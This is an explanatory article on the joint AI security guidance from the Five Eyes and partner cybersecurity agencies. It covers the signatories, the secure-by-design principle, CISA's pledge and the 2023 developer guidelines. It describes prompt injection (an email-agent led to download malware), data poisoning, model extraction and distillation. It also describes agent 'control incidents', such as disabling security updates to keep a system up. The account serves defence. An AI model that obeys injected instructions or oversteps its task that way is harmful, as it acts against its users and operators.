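# Joint Guidelines of National Cybersecurity Agencies for Secure AI

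## The agencies, their documents and the attacks they address

Since November 2023, the national cybersecurity agencies of the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and a changing group of partner countries have published joint, non-binding guidance on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). The documents cover the whole life of an AI system, from choosing a design to deleting old data. Their readers range from companies that build AI to water utilities that buy it.

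### The agencies

Four agencies have led most of the work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises government, business and the public on protecting their computers, and helps when a serious attack succeeds. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Similarly, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), which publishes Australia's advice, is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency. This is why the title pages call it "ASD's ACSC".

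Two agencies share responsibility for cybersecurity in the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency that protects federal civilian networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military and intelligence systems. Canada and New Zealand each have a cyber security centre inside a signals intelligence agency. With the United Kingdom and Australia, these countries form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and their agencies are the core of the group that publishes the joint guidelines. The FBI, which investigates cybercrime, often co-signs them.

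Most of these bodies advise rather than regulate. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, and the NSA has comparable authority over national security systems, but neither can use that authority over a private company that sells an AI model. Some partners have broader powers, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which supervises operators of critical infrastructure under German law but signs AI guidance as an adviser.

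American terms and agency names have been changing, and the older documents keep the older names. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. The NSA's AI Security Center led two of the documents below, but an October press release used the name Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). The agency is also replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and another for AI, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026).

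### The documents

The NCSC, CISA and many partners published the first document in the series, *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (the "2023 guidelines"), in November 2023. The agencies wrote it mainly for providers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model is therefore a provider. The agencies supply their advice "as is" and disclaim liability for any loss from its use, except where the law requires otherwise.

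"Engaging with Artificial Intelligence" followed two months later with advice for customers. It is for medium and large organisations that want to use AI securely, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's release announcement, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024).

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) expands the parts of the 2023 guidelines that deal with deployment and operation. It is written for deployers, meaning organisations that take an AI system made by someone else and run it in their own environment. It covers a hospital that installs a purchased model on its own servers, but not one whose staff open a chatbot in a web browser, because someone else is running that system. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) builds on this guidance and goes into more detail on the data that organisations use to train and operate AI.

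The last two documents deal with AI that can affect other equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers AI in the machinery and software that control physical processes, such as the valves of a treatment plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC co-authored it in collaboration with the NSA's AI Security Center, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, and it appeared on 3 December 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) covers AI agents, which are software that uses a model to choose actions and then carries them out with little or no human involvement at each step.

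| Published | Document | Lead agency | Main intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The 2023 guidelines | NCSC (UK), with CISA | Providers of AI systems |
| 24 January 2024 | "Engaging with Artificial Intelligence" | Australian Signals Directorate | Medium and large organisations that use AI |
| April 2024 | The 2024 deployment guidance | NSA (US), AI Security Center | Organisations that run externally developed AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, above all where threats and stakes are high |
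| May 2025 | The 2025 data guidance | NSA (US), AI Security Center | Organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators |
| 3 December 2025 | The guidance on AI in operational technology | CISA (US) and ASD (Australia) | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| May 2026 | The 2026 agent guidance | Australian Signals Directorate | Government, infrastructure and industry organisations that design, build, deploy or run agents |

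Only the first of the six documents is primarily for the makers of AI. The next four are for organisations that buy, host or use it, and the sixth, on agents, is for both groups.

### What counts as AI

A traditional junk email filter follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as blocking any message that contains a word on a list. A machine-learning model does the same job without the list. To make one, developers give a program thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or wanted. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its classifications mostly match those labels, and the result is the model.

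Suppose a very small filter considers only two things, whether a message contains the word "prize" and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. Training might produce this formula:

score = 2.1 × (contains "prize") − 1.4 × (known sender)

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the filter blocks anything that scores above 1. A stranger's message about a prize scores 2.1 and goes to the junk folder, while the same message from a friend scores 0.7 and reaches the inbox.

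The numbers 2.1 and −1.4 are the model weights. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, produces text in response to text and may have many billions of weights, too many for anyone to read off a rule as one can here. But it is still a set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. The NSA therefore singles out weights as a particularly critical component. They are the product of the computing power, collected data and technical refinements that went into training, and a thief gets the benefit of all of these without paying for them.

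The guidelines from the NCSC and its partners use "AI" to refer only to machine-learning applications, of every type. These applications contain software components (models) that let computers recognise patterns in data and bring context to them "without the rules having to be explicitly programmed by a human", and they generate predictions, recommendations or decisions based on statistical reasoning. The guidelines explicitly exclude rule-based systems, which makes sense in a document about new kinds of attack. A hand-written list of blocked words, for example, has no training data for an attacker to corrupt, and anyone can read it to find out why it blocked a message.

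Not all later documents keep to this scope. The 2024 deployment guidance also covers only machine learning, but for the 2025 data guidance the NSA adopted a definition from US law. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Such a system perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses those models to formulate options. The definition does not mention learning, so it could include some hand-coded systems. CISA and its co-authors drew on the same statute in their guidance on operational technology, but narrowed their focus to machine learning, language models and agents. They allow that operators may also apply the advice to older statistical and logic-based automation. The differences probably matter little in practice, since nearly all the AI-specific advice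 concerns systems that learn from data.

### The attacks

The guidance uses "security" in its ordinary sense of keeping information confidential and keeping data and systems intact and available to the people who need them. Unfair or harmful answers that a model gives without any interference are largely a separate matter, and the NCSC guidelines exclude tests for safety and fairness.

The agencies expect defenders to work from a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. (The term does not refer to a machine learning model.) A threat model for the junk filter could fit on one page. Senders of junk mail will try to evade the filter or retrain it, a competitor may want to copy it, and if it fails, the accounts department will receive forged invoices.

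Many threats to an AI system would be familiar to any security team, because an attacker with a stolen password can copy a file of model weights like any other file. Newer attacks exploit the way the model learns or responds, and the agencies use the research term "adversarial machine learning" for these. The effects they list are worse model performance, unauthorized actions by users, and leaks of sensitive information about the model.

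Data poisoning means corrupting training data or feedback so that the trained model misbehaves. If the junk filter retrains every month on its users' reports, a sender of junk mail can open a few thousand accounts and mark his own prize messages as wanted. The next training run might then lower the weight on "prize" from 2.1 to 0.6, which is below the threshold, and his messages would reach everyone without his having broken into a server or changed any code. The NSA explains that models take their decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The harm can also spread if other developers build their models on the compromised one.

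A simpler trick is to disguise the input without changing the model. The sender writes "pr1ze" instead of "prize", and the score falls to zero. Researchers use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs crafted to produce a wrong verdict.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models. A model typically receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any document it must process as one run of text, and no marking in it reliably separates the instructions from the material to be processed. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in that material, and the model may follow it against the operator's wishes. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email containing a malicious prompt, which leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The prompt can also arrive indirectly, such as through a web page the agent retrieves in a search. The damage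 depends on what the model can do. A chatbot produces a bad answer, while an agent with access to the company's mail can send messages in the company's name.

The NCSC guidelines cover two ways of stealing a model. An attacker may acquire the weights directly, or may query the model through an application or service and reconstruct its behaviour from the answers, which is called model extraction. Queries can sometimes also reveal the model's training data. If the toy filter shows its scores, an attacker can extract it with two messages. The stranger's prize message scores 2.1, which gives one weight, and the friend's scores 0.7, so subtraction gives the other, −1.4. Such arithmetic can't recover a large language model's weights, but an imitator can collect the model's answers in bulk and train a second model on them, a technique known as distillation.

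Distillation is common and legitimate in AI research, and the dispute is over unauthorised use. In the NSA's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targets included variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the companies gained these models' abilities through queries, which differs from stealing the weights. Only American agencies signed the advisory, so it is not international joint guidance.

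### Securing AI, defending with AI, and defending against it

The guidance is about protecting AI systems from attackers who want to corrupt, misuse or copy them. Much of the public discussion of AI and cybersecurity is instead about attackers who use AI against ordinary computers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The attack did not target an AI system, and the remedy was better passwords and a second check. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned of the same danger on 22 June 2026 in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), writing that advanced models would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

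Defenders also use AI to analyse network traffic and find flaws in source code, according to the GAO report, and the field has used some forms of AI for decades. Using AI for defence overlaps with securing AI, because an AI tool that a company buys to monitor its network may itself be the target of poisoning or injection attacks.

The agencies also address incidents that involve no attacker. In October 2026 the NSA, CISA, the US standards institute NIST and others issued practices for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions with real-world effects that its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had already covered such behaviour in the 2026 agent guidance. In one of their examples, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they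 require a restart.

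## What it means for an agency to endorse joint guidance

An agency endorses joint guidance by putting its name and logo on a document that another agency led, which the agencies call "co-sealing". This tells companies in the agency's own country that it agrees with the advice, but does not show how much of the text it wrote. The 23 organisations that CISA announced as co-sealing the 2023 guidelines included CISA and the NCSC, which developed the text, and partners that may have done little more than read a draft.

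A treaty is much stronger than joint guidance because it binds states under international law. Joint guidance is signed by agencies, which cannot normally commit their countries to anything. A regulation binds companies, and a regulator can punish those that break it. Technical standards are closer to joint guidance because they are usually voluntary, but standards bodies try to write requirements that an assessor can check. The NCSC and its partners advise developers to apply "appropriate checks and sanitisation of data and inputs", which an assessor could check only after deciding what was appropriate.

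Some reporters and officials used the grander word "agreement". Satter and Bartz's *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'* described the guidelines as a non-binding agreement between 18 countries with mostly general recommendations. The US homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, called them "an historic agreement". SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) responded, "I wouldn't go that far," but still called them a useful read. The word "agreement" is fair if it means that 23 agencies share a view of good practice, but no state took on an obligation.

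### How the 2023 guidelines came about

In a June 2023 speech at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, compared AI with the internet of the 1990s (*Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*; Cameron, 2023). People then expected users to behave well and gave little thought to security, and attackers still exploit some weaknesses from that time. She argued that AI developers had to build security in from the outset, because they could not count on adding it later, and that individual users should not carry the risk alone. She did not announce the joint guidelines, but her speech already contained much of their reasoning. The guidelines repeat almost word for word her statement that security "can often be a secondary consideration" when development is fast.

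The UK then hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where governments agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. According to *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post by Claire W on the NCSC's blog, the summit stressed a secure-by-design approach, which became the key principle of the guidelines. They appeared 25 days after the summit ended, which is very little time for 23 agencies to write and approve a 20-page document, so the work was probably well under way before the summit.

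CISA announced the guidelines on Sunday 26 November and the NCSC on Monday 27 November. The time difference may fully explain the different dates, since midnight in London is Sunday evening in Washington. Industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries worked with them on the text, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. About 100 guests from industry and government attended a launch event on Monday afternoon.

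Partner agencies also distributed the text themselves. The NSA (2023) released it as one of its Cybersecurity Information Sheets, and New Zealand's NCSC published it on 28 November. A company that has never heard of the British agency may therefore get the same advice from an agency it knows.

### The signatories and contributors

The document names 23 agencies from 18 countries. Three are American (CISA, the NSA and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each. The other 14 countries have one each: Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All seven G7 members are represented. Some signatories do not specialise in cybersecurity, including Poland's digital ministry and a science policy secretariat in Japan's Cabinet Office.

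Press counts differ mainly because writers left different countries out of the number. The NCSC's announcement refers to 17 countries besides the UK, while TechRepublic counted 16 besides the UK and the US. Both make 18 in total. The headline of law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) seems to count the United States twice. The list of signatories in the NCSC's announcement mistakenly leaves out the Polish ministry and has only 22 names.

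The agencies also thank 17 organisations that contributed to the guidelines. Eleven are companies or parts of companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research bodies: the Alan Turing Institute, RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two Stanford programmes. There is no public record of what each organisation contributed. Several of the companies are providers, so they contributed to guidelines that are addressed to them.

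Amazon is not among the 17 listed contributors, although several accounts include it. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had "endorsed and co-sealed" the document, but only the agencies did that. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* names Amazon as a contributor, as does the lawyer Alexandra Brodie of Gowling WLG, who counts 19 contributors. The matching accounts suggest a common source, perhaps an early list that the agencies later corrected. If so, they corrected it quickly, because the copy of the NCSC document that the American Hospital Association posted on 29 November does not list Amazon. The online copy from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also omits Inflection, which leaves 16 names.

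Fifteen of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not endorse the guidelines: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Czechia, Estonia, New Zealand, Norway and Poland endorsed the guidelines but had not signed the declaration.

China's absence is hardly surprising. Many of the signatories are security or intelligence agencies that spend much of their time on Chinese hacking, and Cameron had warned in June that China might use a lead in AI "to secure a dominant role in global affairs". The absence of Ireland or Spain is harder to interpret. The agencies have not published whom they invited, and the Netherlands did sign a later document.

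### What a signature commits an agency to

In the guidelines, the signatories make no commitments about their own conduct. They do not promise to inspect companies, propose laws or buy only products that follow the advice. The "as is" disclaimer also suggests that endorsement carries no such commitments.

The guidance is also worded as voluntary for companies. The agencies "recommend", "suggest" and "urge", and they accept that some of the advice will not apply to every organisation. Most of the advice is in the present tense, as if the reader were already following it, as in "You know where your assets reside". This phrasing avoids the words "must" and "shall", which standards and regulations use for requirements.

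Brodie concludes that a provider will face liability for breaching the guidelines only if it has promised a customer to comply with them. A hospital buying an AI system, for example, could write them into the contract. The supplier would then owe compliance to the hospital, but not to any of the 23 agencies. The guidelines might also matter indirectly in a negligence case, because a court can consider published good practice when deciding what reasonable care required.

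Signing requires little of an agency, which helps explain how the NCSC and CISA collected so many signatures. Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure similarly told Professional Security that guidelines are quick to produce because they need no legislation, though he still thought the two agencies had worked with "impressive speed". Signing still has some value, because an agency that has publicly told developers to test the security of their models before release would find it awkward to tell companies in its own country the opposite. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Satter and Bartz it mattered that so many countries had affirmed that AI "should not just be about cool features" and speed to market.

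Two of the agencies made one promise, in the blog post rather than in the guidelines. Claire W wrote there that the NCSC and CISA "commit to regularly reviewing these guidelines" and welcomed feedback on how organisations had implemented them. The other 21 agencies did not join that commitment.

No revised edition seems to have followed. In April 2026 the Australian copy still gave 27 November 2023 as the date of its last update. That date is weak evidence that no small edits were made, because the copy's contributor list differs from the original's, but the advice is the same. A version of the NCSC guidelines in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, appeared in June 2024 with the same three secure-by-design priorities. The two agencies may have reviewed the text and decided not to change it, but they have not published the result of any such review. They have put new advice into separate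 documents.

How much this matters is debatable. In their June 2026 warning, the Five Eyes agencies also wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). By that measure a text from November 2023 is old, but much of it is general enough to stay useful for longer. For example, the agencies advised developers to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, which is still sound advice for agents that hardly existed at the time.

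### Who signed the later documents

No later document in the series has as many signatories as the first.

| Published | Document | Agencies | Countries | Countries outside the Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The 2023 guidelines | 23 | 18 | 13 |
| January 2024 | "Engaging with Artificial Intelligence" | 15 | 11 | Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden |
| April 2024 | The 2024 deployment guidance | 7 | 5 | None |
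| May 2025 | The 2025 data guidance | 6 | 4 | None |
| December 2025 | The guidance on AI in operational technology | 9 | 7 | Germany, Netherlands |
| May 2026 | The 2026 agent guidance | 6 | 5 | None |

Australia led "Engaging with Artificial Intelligence" with 14 partner agencies from 10 other countries, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The partner lists from CISA (2024) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) match that count and include Sweden, which had not signed the 2023 guidelines.

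Three months later, only agencies from the Five Eyes countries signed the deployment guidance. Anand (2024), in *International Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, lists the NSA, CISA, the FBI and one agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The 2025 data guidance has the same signatories except Canada. Canada did sign the operational technology guidance from CISA and its partners. It also signed the 2026 agent guidance, as recorded in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. The FBI is the only signatory of the 2024 deployment guidance that did not sign the agent guidance.

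Fewer countries signed the later documents, but there is no sign that any agency withdrew its endorsement or quarrelled with the others. Eight of the original 18 countries (Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Italy, Nigeria, Poland and South Korea) signed none of the five documents after the 2023 guidelines. Israel, Japan, Norway and Singapore stopped after the second document, and the Netherlands and Sweden joined after the first. The decline came in early 2024, so the change of US administration in 2025 can't have started it. Absence from a list also doesn't mean that an agency has lost interest in the subject. Germany's BSI and Singapore's government had already produced their own AI security or testing material when the first guidelines came out, and the guidelines recommend it as further reading.

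The other reading is that smaller groups draft faster, which would be a good reason to keep a group small in such a quick-moving field. This is plausible, since every additional agency has to read and approve the text, but the publication dates give it little support. The two documents with the widest lists appeared within two months of each other, while the data guidance, which has the narrowest, came out 13 months after the document before it. The dates don't show how long the drafting took, so they can't rule the explanation out.

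The subject and the lead agency may matter more than speed. The two documents with the widest support were general introductions, one for developers, led by a British agency, and one for users, led by an Australian agency. The NSA, which had existing Five Eyes partners to call on, led the two narrow documents that followed. This does not fully explain the pattern, because Australia also led the guidance on agents, with only Five Eyes partners. For frontier models, the most capable ones, the US agencies did not use an international group. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October 2026 guidance on testing these models came from CISA, the NSA and a centre at the US Department of Commerce.

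Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed all six documents, and Canada has signed five. The only other countries to sign any since January 2024 are Germany and the Netherlands. Fewer countries are signing than before, but without knowing whom the lead agencies invited, one can't tell whether the others declined or were not asked.

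## Secure by design as a principle

The central idea of the 2023 guidelines comes from an earlier joint paper about ordinary software, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which ten agencies from seven countries published on 13 April. In a post the following week, CISA wrote that ten signatures was a record for one of its documents and linked the paper to the new US cybersecurity strategy, which states that end users "bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

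Hundreds of individuals, companies and non-profits commented on CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, and they most often asked for more detail on its three principles. A much longer second edition followed in October 2023, and CISA announced eight more co-sealing agencies for it. The second edition also added AI. It allows that some practices "may need modification" for AI, but it applies the three principles to all AI systems. A month later, the NCSC and its partners adopted the same three principles as the priorities of their AI guidelines.

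### The three commitments

The first commitment is to take ownership of customers' security outcomes. Makers that do this judge their work by whether their customers suffer break-ins, rather than by how much they spend on security. The agencies complain that makers sometimes explain a break-in by saying the customer had not turned on a feature. They would prefer makers to check whether the feature would have stopped the attack and, if so, consider giving it to everyone for free.

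The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability". Software makers should publish information that they usually keep private, such as how many customers run the latest version, which attacks the designers considered, and a full record of the flaws in each product. In response to the concern that this information would help attackers, the agencies say that attackers already succeed without it. They also warn against treating a high number of published flaws as a bad sign, because a maker that searches harder will find more.

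The third commitment is that senior leaders treat security as a business priority. They control budgets and release dates, which security engineers usually don't. The agencies suggest that a company publicly name a top executive responsible for product security, report on product security to its board, and count security work towards pay and promotion.

The October edition is firmer than the April one in places. The April edition described security as "closer to the standard every customer should expect", and the October edition calls it "a right". But the October edition is less strict about old code in languages such as C, which let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. This causes many serious flaws, and the lasting fix is often to rewrite the code in another language, which is expensive. The April edition said that cheaper defences for old code were not enough to count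 as secure by design, while the October edition accepts that they may help in the short term.

### By design, by default, or by the customer

A product is secure by design if its makers build it to give reasonable protection against attackers getting into devices, data and connected infrastructure. It is secure by default if it resists common attacks as delivered, without the customer having to change settings or pay extra. The agencies treat secure by default as a form of secure by design.

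Secure by design and secure by default both contrast with shipping a product with loose settings and a "hardening guide", which lists changes customers can make to secure it. Many customers never learn that the guide exists, and others lack the skill to follow it. CISA and its partners want manufacturers to ship products locked down instead, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting.

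Audit logs, which record who logged in to a product and what they did there, are a simple example. If an online accounting service charges extra for its logs, a small firm that doesn't buy them cannot find out after a break-in which files the intruder opened. If the logs are free and run from the first day, the service is secure by default in this respect. Secure design takes more work because the developers have to decide early which events to record and how to stop an intruder from erasing the records. The agencies ask for free logs that are on by default because many customers see the value of logs only after an incident.

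The same distinction applies to an AI assistant that can read and send email. If the assistant starts with full access to the mailbox and an administrator has to find the setting that limits this access, the customer has to secure the product. Under the NCSC guidelines, developers should make the most secure settings the default, explain riskier capabilities and require users to opt in to them. An assistant built this way has no access to email until the user grants it.

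That default stops protecting users once they turn the access on, as most people who buy an email assistant will. After that, their protection depends on the design. If the software around the model lets it draft messages but sends nothing until the user clicks a button, a malicious instruction hidden in an incoming email can't by itself cause a message to be sent.

### The argument for moving the burden

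The case for secure by design starts from the claim that makers know most about the flaws in their products. They have the source code and receive the bug reports, while their customers' IT staff are often overloaded and may not know how attackers work. The agencies accept that customers know some things the maker doesn't, such as which data they put into the product and what else is on their network, and ask makers to watch how customers use the product and check whether its security features work in practice. The claim is less true of an AI provider that builds on another company's model, and the AI documents address this when they divide up the duties.

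Secure by design also assumes that a maker can fix a flaw once for everyone. If 10,000 customers each take an hour to tighten a setting, they spend 10,000 hours on a change that the maker could have made in one release. CISA's *Categorically unsafe software* recommends that makers remove whole classes of flaw instead of fixing each defect separately. SQL injection is a standard example of such a class. If a website pastes a visitor's surname into a database command, an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. With parameterised queries, the site sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command. A maker that uses them throughout its code also removes the injection flaws that nobody has found yet.

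A model's behaviour is harder to repair than a conventional software flaw because there is no faulty line of code to correct. In prompt injection, as in SQL injection, an attacker passes off an instruction as data, but language models have no reliable equivalent of the parameterised query. Developers can make the attack less likely to work by training the model to ignore such instructions, but a reworded one may still succeed.

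The agencies recommend putting controls around the model, such as the limits on its actions in the NCSC guidelines. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, so the provider can still set them once for everyone. Providers should also tell users which remaining risks they are accepting and advise them on safe use. This approach is strong where the danger lies in what the model can do, as with the email assistant, but weaker where it lies in what the model writes. Advice on safe use also closely resembles the hardening guides that CISA and its partners had criticised, because the customer again has to read it and act on it.

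Makers also lack the incentive to do this work. Most buyers can't judge the quality of a product's code, so they can't easily tell a careful maker from a careless one, and the careful maker has probably spent more and released later. Resilient Cyber's *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)* notes that many people consider cybersecurity a market failure for reasons like these.

Some makers argue that they should not have to pay for security that few customers request. The agencies reply that few customers will call to complain and that many do not understand what the features do. They add that makers rarely charge extra for keeping a service available or its data intact. Those costs are included in the price everyone pays, like the cost of seatbelts in a new car. The agencies admit that development may cost more but expect makers to save on maintenance and patching in the long run, though they give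 no figures for either.

The reply shows that low demand is poor evidence of low need, but a maker who pays for security still may not earn the money back. The seatbelt comparison even suggests that the maker would not, since US federal rules have required seatbelts in new cars since 1968.

The most serious objection is that a voluntary appeal does not change vendors' incentives. The agencies' main reply is that customers can change them through "secure by demand", which means asking vendors hard questions, writing security into contracts and coordinating requests with other buyers. That may work for a bank or a government department, but it is less promising for small organisations, which by the agencies' own account lack the money, time and expertise.

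Governments were also considering stronger measures. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the voluntary effort as a step towards the Biden administration's goal of making software manufacturers liable for vulnerabilities. Both editions of the paper also cite the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which imposes legal security duties on manufacturers. The software trade association SIIA strongly supported the paper's aims but asked for flexible principles over rigid controls. The objection seems right about the paper alone, but a better defence of the paper is that it gives lawmakers and buyers an agreed description of what to demand.

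### The pledge

In May 2024 CISA asked makers of business software, including cloud services, to commit publicly to the principle by signing its *Secure by Design Pledge*. Signers promise a good-faith effort to make measurable progress on the pledge's seven goals within a year.

| Goal | What the signer tries to achieve |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More users have a second login check besides the password |
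| Default passwords | Fewer products arrive with a password that every copy shares |
| Classes of vulnerability | One or more types of flaw become much rarer across its products |
| Security patches | Customers install more of the updates that fix flaws |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Outsiders can test products and report flaws in good faith without legal threats |
| Vulnerability records | Public entries for flaws are prompt and accurate, and include the type of error |
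| Evidence of intrusions | Customers can more easily find traces of a break-in, for example in logs |

Industry had some influence on these terms. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA promotes secure by design principles with industry pledge*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worked with CISA after the pledge's initial release and was happy that the agency took its feedback. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that the goals are not binding and that CISA would have little recourse if signers pursued only the ones they liked. It contrasted the pledge with a British law against default passwords in smart devices.

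CISA named 68 signers when it launched the pledge, and the number later grew to "hundreds". Far fewer appear to have reported on their progress. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, in a version that probably dates from 2025, lists only ten companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft and Snowflake. Ten equals about one in seven of the first 68, and at most one in twenty of all signers if "hundreds" means 200 or more. Ten is a minimum, because others may have reported on their own websites without telling CISA.

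These companies describe useful changes. Amazon Web Services widened its requirement for a second login check, Cloudflare improved its audit logs, and Snowflake announced that it would stop accepting a password alone by November 2025. Snowflake's change is secure by default in its simplest form, because customers no longer have to choose the safer login.

Nobody checked the reports on CISA's behalf. The agency states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge" and that a company's place on the list is no assurance that its products are secure. It also seems not to have published how many signers met each goal. Companies that improved might have done so without signing, since large customers and insurers were already asking for multi-factor authentication.

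The pledge is even weaker evidence about AI. None of its goals concerns models or training data, and no report title on CISA's list mentions AI. At best, the pledge tests whether software companies will take on more of the security burden when an agency asks them to.

Later data on software flaws are discouraging. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) covers a review CISA published in August 2026. In CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have been on a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security concluded that years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered", and criticised the review for not addressing why. It suggested that software makers resist "owning security outcomes" partly because the phrase may imply legal liability.

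The 41.5% figure shows that the problem the pledge was meant to reduce was still large two years later, but it doesn't show whether the pledge worked. The catalogue includes products whose makers never signed, and flaws in code older than the pledge. A fair test would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, before and after May 2024.

The two officials who led the initiative, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have since left CISA. In November 2026 they founded a non-profit to continue the work, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. In their launch post, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) wrote that the industry's incentives still "reward speed to market over customer safety". They were also asking for donations, which gives them a reason to stress how much remains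 to be done. Still, they had spent years asking companies to change voluntarily, and they now want to change market forces and government policy as well.

CISA still promotes the principle. In its alert about the August review, reprinted in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, the agency again stressed secure by design. A month earlier, it had issued guidance with the NSA and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands on vulnerability disclosure, the subject of the pledge's fifth goal (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). It is unclear whether the pledge is still open to new signers.

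## What the 2023 guidelines ask developers to do

The 2023 document contains 17 guidelines, arranged by stage of a system's life: four for design, four for development, five for deployment, and four for operation and maintenance. Many are very general because the NCSC and its partners wrote them for every kind of machine learning.

Suppose a software firm sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. The assistant answers shoppers' questions in a chat window, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The firm uses a larger company's language model rather than training its own, and sends each conversation to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The firm also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. According to Claire W, the agencies aimed the guidelines primarily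 at providers that use hosted models or external APIs, as this firm does.

### Secure design

The agencies first recommend that leaders understand the threats to AI systems, developers learn secure coding, and users receive guidance on the risks. At the firm, this could be as simple as the developers spending an afternoon trying to persuade their own assistant to give a refund it should refuse.

The firm then models the threats. Some shoppers will want refunds for goods they have kept, a thief may want other shoppers' addresses, and anyone can hide an instruction in a product review that the assistant will later read. The agencies also want developers to consider what happens if a component "behaves unexpectedly", so the threat model should cover an assistant that invents a returns policy with no attacker involved. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*,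 which the UK government commissioned for a later voluntary code, discusses a very similar chatbot. It suggests that the threat model also cover functions the developer does not use. If the model accepts images, for example, the firm should ask what an attacker could do with one, even if the chat window only takes text.

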